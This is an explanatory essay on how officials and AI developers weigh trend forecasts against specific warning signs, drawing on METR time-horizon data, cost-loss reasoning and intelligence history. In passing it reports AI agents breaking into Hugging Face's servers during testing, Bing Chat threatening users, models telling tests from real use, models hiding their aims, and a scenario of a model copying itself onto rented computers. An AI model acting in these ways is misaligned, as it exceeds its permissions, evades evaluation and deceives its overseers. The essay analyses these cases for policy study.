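# How governments and AI developers respond to capability forecasts and to specific warning signs

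## Trend forecasts, specific warning signs and what counts as a response

Since 2023, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released AI systems with quickly growing abilities, and people inside and outside those companies have warned governments and the public about where the growth leads. Some warnings are forecasts, in which an analyst extends the trend of past progress and concludes that AI will reach a given level by a given year. Others start from something that has already happened, such as a failed safety test or a break-in by an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision). Forecasts tend to come early and rest on thin evidence, and the much better evidence from incidents may come too late. The choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence is called the evidence dilemma, and developers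 and governments have settled it differently from case to case.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known chart of AI progress. METR is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, and its chart plots the length of task that the strongest systems can complete. The curve rises steeply, which shows officials that AI capability is growing, roughly how fast, and that plans built around today's systems will soon be out of date. But they can't tell from the chart what harm to expect, when or where to expect it, or whose system will cause it. The chart also doesn't show them how to respond, because the same curve could accompany a wave of cyberattacks or just cheaper software.

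In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the chart, this break-in gives an official a date, a victim, a responsible company and the beginnings of a remedy (close the hole, stop the test, find out who approved it). But one break-in can't show whether it was a freak event, whether the next model will do the same more readily, or whether a rival's agents would behave the same way. To answer those questions, the official still needs the chart or something like it.

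A trend forecast is a projection of how AI capability in general will grow, based on past data or expert judgement rather than a particular incident. A specific warning sign is a particular observation, such as a test result, a demonstration or an incident, that points to an identifiable danger. Some warning signs are also warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that observers take as evidence of worse to come. For example, a failed safety test that only a few engineers hear about is a warning sign but not a warning shot.

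Trend forecasts need not contain a date. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of evidence for policymakers backed by 30 countries. They noted that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Because of this pace of progress, they suggested that institutions might need to "brace for impact".

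### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence analysts have long worked with a similar distinction. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as warning of specific incidents. The analyst tries to find out who will strike what target, when, where and how, so that officials can stop or blunt the attack. Strategic warning concerns a change in the character or level of a danger, well before there are signs of any one incident, and is meant to help officials decide how much general readiness to pay for. Davis compares this with a homeowner who does not know when a burglar will come but can still buy lights, locks and an alarm. The homeowner has to pay for them without being sure that a burglar will ever come.

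A trend forecast about AI is strategic warning in this sense. Specific AI warning signs match tactical warning less closely. Davis's tactical analyst tries to detect an attack before it happens, whereas many AI warning signs are themselves incidents and can warn only of the next one.

Officials can believe a strategic warning and still do too little. Davis concluded from the public record that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence officers warned that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely and many policy officials were convinced, but protective measures still fell short. Specific warnings can also fail to prompt action, because officials remember false alarms, have other business, and fear the cost of measures that may turn out to be unnecessary. However, the political scientist Erik Dahl has found in his work on surprise attacks that precise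 warnings are the ones officials tend to act on.

Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, recommends phasing out the pair of terms because writers use them in contradictory ways. Many draw the line by time, calling a warning tactical when the attack is imminent. Some draw it by the rank of the person who must decide, and Davis draws it by breadth. The complaint has force for AI, where a warning's breadth doesn't determine how near the danger is. A forecast that AI will transform its own development next year is broad and near, while a laboratory test that shows a model giving slightly useful advice on pathogens is narrow, and the harm may be years off. The distinction between trend forecasts and specific signs is based on breadth, not on how soon the danger will arrive.

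### The scale between a trend and an event

Warnings about AI range from broad to specific. The broadest is the claim that AI ability will keep growing. A forecast that AI systems will finish month-long software tasks by a certain year is narrower. A forecast that one company's next model will cross a named danger line is even narrower, and it gives officials a company to contact and a rough date. A test showing that a model has crossed the line is more specific still, and an incident outside the laboratory is the most specific sign. Proctor describes a comparable grading in the US Defense Department's warning network, whose four "watch conditions" run from an environment in which a crisis could arise to an imminent crisis. There is less room for preventive decisions as the signs become less ambiguous.

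Not every danger moves steadily along the scale, with the evidence becoming clearer as the harm approaches. Grabo argued in *Strategic Warning*, an article on the problem of timing, that the history of warfare does not support expecting such a progression. An attacker's large deployments are visible weeks or months ahead, but the last steps are easy to hide. Japanese forces in Manchuria watched the Soviet build-up for about seven months and judged correctly that an attack could come at any time after 1 August 1945, but they had no immediate warning when it came on the night of 8 August. AI development may follow the same pattern, since test scores of released models are public while the models that companies use internally are not.

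Several terms recur at different points of the scale, and the time horizon comes first because so many forecasts rest on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper of March 2025, introduced the measure. METR estimates how long skilled people take over each task in a collection that consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

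P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human completion time, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty. It does not mean that the agent works alone for that long, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and was erratic on the rest.

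If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after m months it is H₀ × 2^(m/d). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that d had been about seven months since 2019, and later estimates are closer to four. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 if d is seven months and 64 if d is four. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

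The formula looks more exact than the data behind it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, so at four months per doubling, the measurement is compatible with forecast dates about 15 months apart. The doublings also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that such charts greatly overstate what the systems achieve in real work. An official who does not act on the chart may therefore have a better reason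 than inattention.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a specified measure if a model shows that level of ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they settle who will act and how without requiring anyone to predict when action will be needed. But it also notes that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

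One threshold concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and each successor speeds up work on the next. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic sets the threshold at the point where its own models help it make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that progress was running at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed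 already. But if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, a simple calculation puts the speed-up from AI at 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. Naming a threshold makes a warning more specific, but people can still disagree about whether it has been crossed.

### Four kinds of response

The weakest response to a warning is acknowledgement, where a government or company says it takes the warning seriously but changes nothing else. Speeches, communiqués and most open letters are acknowledgements. A considered decision not to act also falls into this category if it is recorded with reasons. Writers on intelligence disagree about whether a warning that leads to such a decision has succeeded. According to Proctor, the prevailing view is that success requires preventive action, while the US Defense Department's warning handbook also counts a decision not to act as a success.

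Preparation builds the ability to cope later, through money, staff, plans, tests or security. Its quality is hard to judge from an announcement. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining a particular crisis, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and asking who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. In their pilot, they judged that governments could seldom use the necessary powers in time unless they had prepared. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two raters scoring each, so it illustrates the method more than it measures any government's preparedness.

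Constraints limit what a developer may train, use or release. A test counts as preparation if its results only go into a report, but as a constraint if the model must pass before the developer can release it. It also matters who can enforce the limit. A company can drop its own promise when a rival pulls ahead, and Mengesha and colleagues expect companies to do so under commercial pressure unless somebody verifies and enforces the promise.

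A reversal loosens or removes an earlier constraint, such as when a legislature postpones a duty or a developer deletes a pledge to pause. Reversals need a separate category because counting only new measures would make any government or company look steadily more careful.

Warnings can also speed developers up. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes companies competing for longer time horizons and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to reach a similar result for warning events. In its model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. A warning shot that only raises everyone's estimate of that harm therefore does not reduce the pressure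 to race, and it can increase the pressure on developers who rate their own chances above a rival's. Only a change in the payoffs, such as legal liability, alters the outcome. These results depend on the strong assumption that the runner-up gets almost nothing.

A lack of response is not always a failure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous capability, that support for research and talent should continue regardless of forecasts, and that labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. By this standard, a government need not change its labour laws in response to a forecast of mass unemployment alone.

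Response lag is the time between a warning and the first action that can be traced to it. For an incident, the lag should start when the actor in question learned of it, which may be after it happened and before the public heard. A trend has no such moment, so the fairest substitute is the first dated publication that the actor could have read. If no action has followed yet, one can give only a minimum lag. The same lag matters more when capabilities grow faster. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, an official who takes eight months to respond faces systems with a horizon four times as long as the one in the warning.

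### Tying a response to a warning

Suppose a company tightens its security a week after a break-in, but had followed the trend in break-ins for two years and already had a plan and a budget. The forecast then led to the new security measures, and the break-in affected only their timing, even though it looks like the cause. Davis expected the two kinds of warning to work together in this way, since good strategic warning gets officials the resources they later need against specific threats.

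Responses to AI incidents are hard to separate from responses to rising capability, because capability has risen throughout the period since 2023. Nobody can observe how governments would have responded to the same incidents had capability stayed flat. But there have been periods when capability rose without a prominent incident, and what people did in those periods is the best evidence on whether forecasts alone lead anyone to act.

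Motives are also mixed. A developer that holds back a model may fear misuse, but it may also lack the computing capacity to serve customers, want to advertise the model's power, or hope to influence a bill. A minister may found an institute because of a forecast or because a summit is due. Citing METR's chart proves little about motive, since many readers, according to The Indian Express, search it for confirmation of what they already believed. Outsiders can seldom check a company's stated reasons. Anthropic itself invited METR to an 11-week investigation, yet Rodriguez reports that the company redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version.

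Some kinds of evidence can still help show whether a forecast or an incident prompted a measure. A dated draft, budget line or set of minutes from before an incident shows that the measure did not originate with the incident. A trigger that a developer published in advance is stronger evidence. If the developer promised a restriction at a certain test result, got that result and then imposed the restriction, it is hard to attribute the restriction to anything else, provided nobody changed the threshold in between. Action taken before any incident had occurred suggests that the forecast prompted it, especially if the actor lost revenue or political support as a result. Comparing rivals also helps. If two companies faced the same trend and tightened security by the same amount in the same month, but only one had suffered a break-in, direct experience of a break-in probably did not make the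 difference, although the second company may have read about the first. If a limit lapses once news coverage of an incident fades, while capability keeps rising, the incident was probably the reason the limit had lasted.

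## Why a trend and an event carry different weight with decision-makers

Officials who ignore a forecast and act only after an incident are sometimes careless, but waiting for a specific sign can also be the right decision. It depends on how likely the danger is, what downsides a response would have, and how much good the response would still do if it came later.

### When waiting is the right decision

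Suppose a government is considering a measure against some danger. Under the cost-loss rule, which a farmer could equally use to decide whether to cover a crop after a frost forecast, the government should act if

p × r × L > C

A measure is worth taking when p > C/(rL), where p is the chance of harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, r is the share of that loss the measure would avert, and C is the cost of the measure. If the measure costs 1 unit and would avert half of a loss of 50, it is worth taking when p is above 1/25, or 4%.

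If a trend supports only a 2% probability that the danger is real, the government would be spending one unit to save an expected half unit, so it should wait. Suppose a model then fails a safety test, and that failure is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. That is high enough to justify the spending, so an official would be right to wait when there was only the trend and right to act after the failed test.

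But if the trend already supported a 10% probability, the measure was worth two and a half times its cost before the test failed. Waiting was then a mistake, unless the official could count on seeing a sign in time. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and, at the same five-to-one ratio, in 18% of the cases where it isn't. Acting at once has an expected net gain of 1.5 units. Acting only if the sign appears has an expected net gain of about 2, because the official usually saves the cost when there is no danger. But late measures often achieve less. If the measure would avert only a quarter of the loss by the time the sign appeared, the gain from waiting would fall to about 0.9, and acting at once would be better.

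The rule also gives a reason to respond to forecasts with preparation and to incidents with constraints. With the other numbers unchanged, a plan or a small testing team that costs 0.2 units is worthwhile at any probability above 0.8%, so the trend's 2% is enough to justify it. A constraint that costs 5 units, perhaps because it delays a valuable product for months, is worthwhile only above 20%, and even the failed test doesn't justify it.

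These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has agreed on the real ones for AI. For someone who thinks the possible loss is a thousand times larger, a probability of 0.004% is enough to justify the original measure. People who want action now and people who want to wait disagree largely about L and p, and both may be reasoning soundly.

### The cost of starting late

How far r falls while officials wait depends partly on how quickly the danger is growing. If capability doubles every d months, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

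months to threshold = d × log₂(threshold / present level)

A system at one eighth of the threshold is three doublings away, which takes 12 months if the doubling time is four months and 21 months if it is seven. Measuring the system's present level too high by a factor of two moves the forecast date by only one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the length of the whole forecast in proportion.

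Suppose a rule takes 20 months to make, and legislators start when a system crosses the threshold. If capability doubles every four months, it will double five more times before the rule comes into force, reaching about 32 times the threshold. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 7 times the threshold. To have the rule in force on the day of the crossing, legislators would have to start when the best systems were at about 3% of the threshold in the first case and 14% in the second, when they would have little evidence except the trend.

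The 20 months are an assumption, and many laws take longer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The technology can also change while lawmakers work. For example, some rules apply to models trained with more than a given amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make such rules less effective.

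The calculation is less alarming for decision-makers who can act faster. A company can withdraw a model in a day, and a regulator that already has the legal powers may need only weeks. A model with 32 times the capability is also not necessarily 32 times as dangerous, because the harm it can do may jump at one level of ability and barely change over the next several doublings.

### How people misjudge growth

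Few people extrapolate exponential growth well in their heads. In an experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, participants saw the first years of an index that grew about 2.7-fold a year and had to predict its value in the tenth year. Extrapolation gives about 22,000, but 90 percent of the participants answered with less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, fitted such answers with a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor but shrink the exponent, typically to less than a fifth of its true value. Anyone who treated AI progress this way would expect five doublings to multiply a quantity by about two instead of 32. More data points didn't improve people's estimates, so officials won't necessarily read METR's chart better as new models are added.

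People misjudge exponential growth less when the numbers are presented in certain ways. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found considerably smaller errors when they showed people a decreasing series instead of a growing one, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than graphs then met the statistical norm. *Intuition and exponential growth* tested how well people estimate the effect of reducing a high growth rate to a low one, which is closer to a policy question. The participants were highly educated and knew about exponential growth bias, yet they vastly underestimated the effect. Their error was smaller when the researchers stated growth as a doubling time. Officials who share this bias will therefore underestimate both growth and the value of measures that slow it. In the 20-month example, lengthening the doubling time from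 four months to seven cuts the final level by more than three quarters.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether correcting these misperceptions changes what people want done. They ran three studies of Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses rose in a nearly straight line while the actual cases followed a curve. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did. In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that US cases were doubling every three days and that many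 people forget that growth speeds up. Their guesses came closer to the true curve, and they supported social distancing more than the control group did.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half gave an answer directly, and half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Although both groups had the same facts, working through the steps made the second group's final estimates 173% higher and its support for distancing and a lockdown stronger.

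This is limited evidence about AI. Lammers and colleagues measured what people said minutes later and didn't test whether anyone changed their behaviour. The virus was also already filling hospitals. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If that is right, people learn to read a trend most easily after events have made it vivid, and an AI incident could lead officials to take seriously the forecasts they had already seen and put aside.

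Researchers could also check the guesses about past cases against recorded numbers. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI capability in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. If an official expects less progress than the trend implies, it is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether the official has made the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found or expects data and energy shortages to slow progress.

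### Votes for relief and the price of false alarms

Politicians who understand a forecast may still gain nothing by acting on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, mostly direct payments such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Their regressions controlled for fixed differences between counties and for factors that affected all counties in a given election year.

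Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. They suggest several possible reasons for the voters' behavior. Relief goes to particular people, while a flood barrier serves everyone. Journalists report on rescues but seldom on drainage. The benefits of preparedness may also arrive after the president has left office, and nobody can see the damage that a barrier prevented. Most of these reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI safety, where success may mean that an attack does not happen.

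Spending has followed these incentives. US federal authorities spent 3% of their disaster money on preparedness from 1985 to 2010 and 97% on relief, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), an article on research by Bechtel and Mannino. The research suggests that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters. So an AI incident may not by itself create demand for preparation, since the public may only want help for the victims and a fix for the particular fault.

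However, some evidence suggests that voters do value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor published in 2022, reports that voters want more money for both, while legislators remain more willing to spend on relief. Voters may favour preparedness without choosing a president because of it, which would reconcile this with the earlier finding. The summary adds that figures for a state's past disaster costs can raise support for preparedness even without modelled estimates of future damage. A politician who wants money for AI preparedness might therefore do better by citing the costs of past incidents than by citing a forecast, provided there have been incidents with measurable costs.

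Acting early under the cost-loss rule also guarantees false alarms. An official who acts at a probability of 9% will prepare for about ten dangers that fail to appear for each one that does. At the 4% break-even point, the ratio is 24 to one. Even if each decision is correct, the official will still get a reputation for raising false alarms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

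Armies have exploited this loss of trust. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts how Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until Israeli analysts saw the troops there as routine. The analysts then read the preparations for the attack of October 1973 as one more exercise. Alarming AI test results could come to seem routine in the same way if each one preceded an uneventful release. But Egypt was deceiving its enemy, so the case doesn't show how quickly people lose faith in honest warnings, or how much it would help to state the odds frankly.

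### Short planning horizons, secrecy and competition

Government procedure can keep a forecast from reaching officials who might act on it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks its assessors judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The UK system also requires a likelihood estimate for each risk, and it treats AI more as a slow influence on other dangers than as a possible source of sudden crises. A two-year limit is reasonable for threats that change slowly, but much less so for one that doubles every four months. If a rule takes 20 months to complete, a danger that enters the assessment two years ahead leaves officials four months to decide whether to make the rule.

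An incident bypasses these procedures because officials no longer need to estimate when it might occur. But it draws attention to that particular danger. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without a regular way of choosing priorities, governments react to whichever risk is most prominent at the time.

Officials also see less of the evidence than developers do. Bengio and colleagues write that companies know what safety problems arose during a model's development and how it performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. Outsiders can therefore follow the general trend and read about public incidents, but may know little about the failed tests in between, which would often be the most useful warnings. Even developers can't fully rely on their tests, because models now more often distinguish a test from real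 use, and a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release. A clean test result should therefore lower the estimated risk only a little, and officials who wait for a clear warning sign may never see one.

A developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and much of the harm from a bad model falls on people who never bought it. Governments face a similar trade-off when they treat AI as a matter of national strength. Mengesha similarly argues that companies are reluctant to bind themselves because they profit from speed, while the benefits of resilience spread across society. Vague plans also leave a company room to bargain with regulators and competitors, so managers resist writing down exact triggers.

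Cooperation is even harder when no one knows where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is or what crossing it would do, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player holds back because they expect the others to. A trend forecast leaves developers in roughly the same position because it rarely identifies the capability level at which disaster begins.

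A public incident can help, because every company then knows that the others have seen the same evidence. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that an incident is unlikely to slow the race unless a government or an insurer uses it to make the careless company pay.

### A warning shot is a conclusion

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web search chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. Some observers took the threats as an early sign that developers could not control their models, while others found them funny. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft focused on patching the problem and never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

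The writer Gwern Branwen drew on Bing Chat to argue that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can dismiss it as an easily patched bug. A weak model's early attempt at deception will look clumsy or even endearing, because the model can't carry out its threats. When the company fixes the behavior and no harm follows, people get used to such incidents. They may even find a near miss reassuring, like those who argue that the close calls of the Cold War show how unlikely nuclear war was. People who promise to take a danger seriously after a warning shot have therefore committed to very little, because they will also decide what counts as one.

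People disagree about the factor of five in the earlier calculation. Someone who thinks a threatening chatbot is five times as likely in a world where developers are losing control will raise their estimate from 2% to 9%. Someone who thinks any model trained on text from the web will produce a few threats, whether or not it is dangerous, will use a factor of one and stay at 2%. Neither has misread the event, but people with a product to sell or a bill to pass have a motive to choose the factor that suits them.

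Gwern's argument goes too far if it means that all events are equally open to interpretation. Engineers can often reproduce a failure, trace its cause and check whether it happens in other models, and each step narrows the range of factors that a reasonable person could blame. It helps if the developer publishes its records. If the cause stays secret, the incident is mostly useful to people who want support for a view they already hold.

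Another remedy is to decide in advance what will count as a warning, which if-then commitments attempt to do. But people find it hard to agree even before they know the outcome. Copple describes a meeting of US military planners who tried to define an unambiguous warning of war. After more than 90 minutes, they were further apart than when they started. Relying on an agreed definition is also risky. Israeli intelligence had a widely accepted checklist of what Egypt would need before it attacked, including long-range air power, but Egypt attacked in 1973 without that air power. Copple concludes that planners should base their plans on ambiguous warning, because an unambiguous one may never come.

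### How much evidence to demand

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the "evidence dilemma", the problem of whether to act before the evidence is clear, to loss of control, in which AI systems no longer act under human direction. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. If the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a great deal of advance work on technical problems and on governments' ability to test and regulate models. Waiting for a clear sign might not leave enough time for that work, at least if progress is extremely fast and models often hide aims that differ from those of their developers. However, the report also says that policymakers should consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises. The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench measures that don't work.

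Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would cause them. The paper accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting to observe harm before fixing it where the harm would be severe. Deferral assumes that developers will foresee each risk before it becomes real, and that safety research will speed up along with everything else. Of the two assumptions, the second is more doubtful for a company under competitive pressure.

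Other writers want more evidence before governments act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of the risks behind them. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish the marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that a probability of disaster from highly advanced AI is meaningless, because there are no past cases with which to calibrate it. If they are right, nobody can assign a value to p, and the cost-loss rule gives no answer.

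Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is slanted. Companies choose what to disclose, and harms that are hard to measure attract less research. Technology companies also employ or fund a large share of AI researchers. A new kind of failure leaves no record until it happens, so a long run of good results can be misleading. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which called for further research to delay regulation. They also complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article didn't list. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note that some affiliations were missing.

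The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the most serious AI risks are still predictions, so a person can honestly find the evidence for them weak. By the mid-1960s, researchers had extensive data linking smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was denying harm that had already occurred. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

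More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. A company with no duty to keep records has reason not to document dangers, and they quote ordinary legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in court. They list 15 goals for process rules. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom one, its AI Security Institute.

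This fits the cost-loss rule. Process rules have a low C, so a trend can justify them. They also make later signs more informative and leave officials better placed to act on one before r has fallen. Bommasani's group would not necessarily object, since their high standard applies only to measures that commit a government heavily, and they too called for incident reporting and a register. The remaining disagreement is largely about how burdensome process rules would be. Casper and colleagues say that unnecessary registration paperwork does negligible harm. They are probably right, but independent assessments of every leading model are a larger burden, and a company could reasonably fear that regulators will use what it reports to justify tighter limits later. Casper and colleagues answer that if better information persuades a democratic government to act, it has served its purpose.

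In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, transparency requirements and incident reporting.

None of this answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the probability itself. Mengesha and colleagues avoid needing a probability by asking which government abilities would help across many crises. In their small pilot, getting institutions to respond quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis, the power to contain a model already in use came first, and quick institutional response dropped almost to the bottom.

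## Earlier warnings: surprise attacks, the ozone layer, the year 2000 bug and pandemics

Governments received forecasts and specific warnings of other dangers long before AI, and historians now know the outcomes of many of those cases. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a serious failure. Surprise attacks and pandemics mostly support this view. The history of the ozone layer supports only part of it, and the year 2000 bug is a clear exception, at least for what governments and companies did within their own countries.

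### Surprise attacks

After a surprise attack, investigators nearly always find that somebody had given a warning. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that intelligence is most useful when the warning is precise enough to show what the attackers are planning and the people in charge are willing to listen to it. He rejects the usual explanation, shared by the 9/11 Commission, that surprise attacks succeed because analysts lack imagination and agencies fail to put scattered clues together.

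A broad warning fails the first condition even if it is accurate. Before 9/11, the US Federal Aviation Administration received a warning that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs. In Erik Dahl's view, officials were unconvinced because there was no solid evidence (*Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*, published by START, a terrorism research consortium). Long-range forecasts have had a similar reception. According to a 2012 column in Small Wars Journal, it was hard to see any connection between the US intelligence community's Global Trends reports and changes in policy.

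Dahl's best-known comparison is between Pearl Harbor and Midway. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the US fleet's annual exercises since 1928. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid. The American forces were still unready when Japan attacked on 7 December. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii then spent months on the Japanese naval code JN-25 and, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, read enough of it to conclude that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, believed them, and in June 1942 his smaller force surprised and defeated the Japanese.

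Both conditions changed between Pearl Harbor and Midway, so the comparison can't show how much each of them mattered. Sculerati, reviewing Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), sees the main difference as commanders being receptive before Midway but not before Pearl Harbor. Reinhold, in another review of the book, understands Dahl to say that the Americans also lacked tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016), a journal article, offers a rival explanation that stresses the decisive influence of two individuals, one of whom convinced Nimitz that his analysis was trustworthy.

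The attack on Pearl Harbor probably helped make commanders receptive. Something similar happened in New York in 1993. A few months after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, the FBI stopped another group that planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other landmarks. The same agencies had failed to prevent the earlier attack. Dahl argues that the bombing made them look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found. If he is right, an event can prepare leaders to act on a later specific warning that they might otherwise have ignored.

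*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped 128 of them, including 89 planned mainly inside the United States or aimed mainly at targets there. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop 66 of those 89, while intercepted communications played a part in 11 and the interrogation of detainees in seven. A single tip exposed one of the plots. A shop employee in New Jersey saw men firing rifles in a video that customers wanted copied to DVD, and he called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants among the men, watched them for 15 months and arrested them when they tried to buy machine guns.

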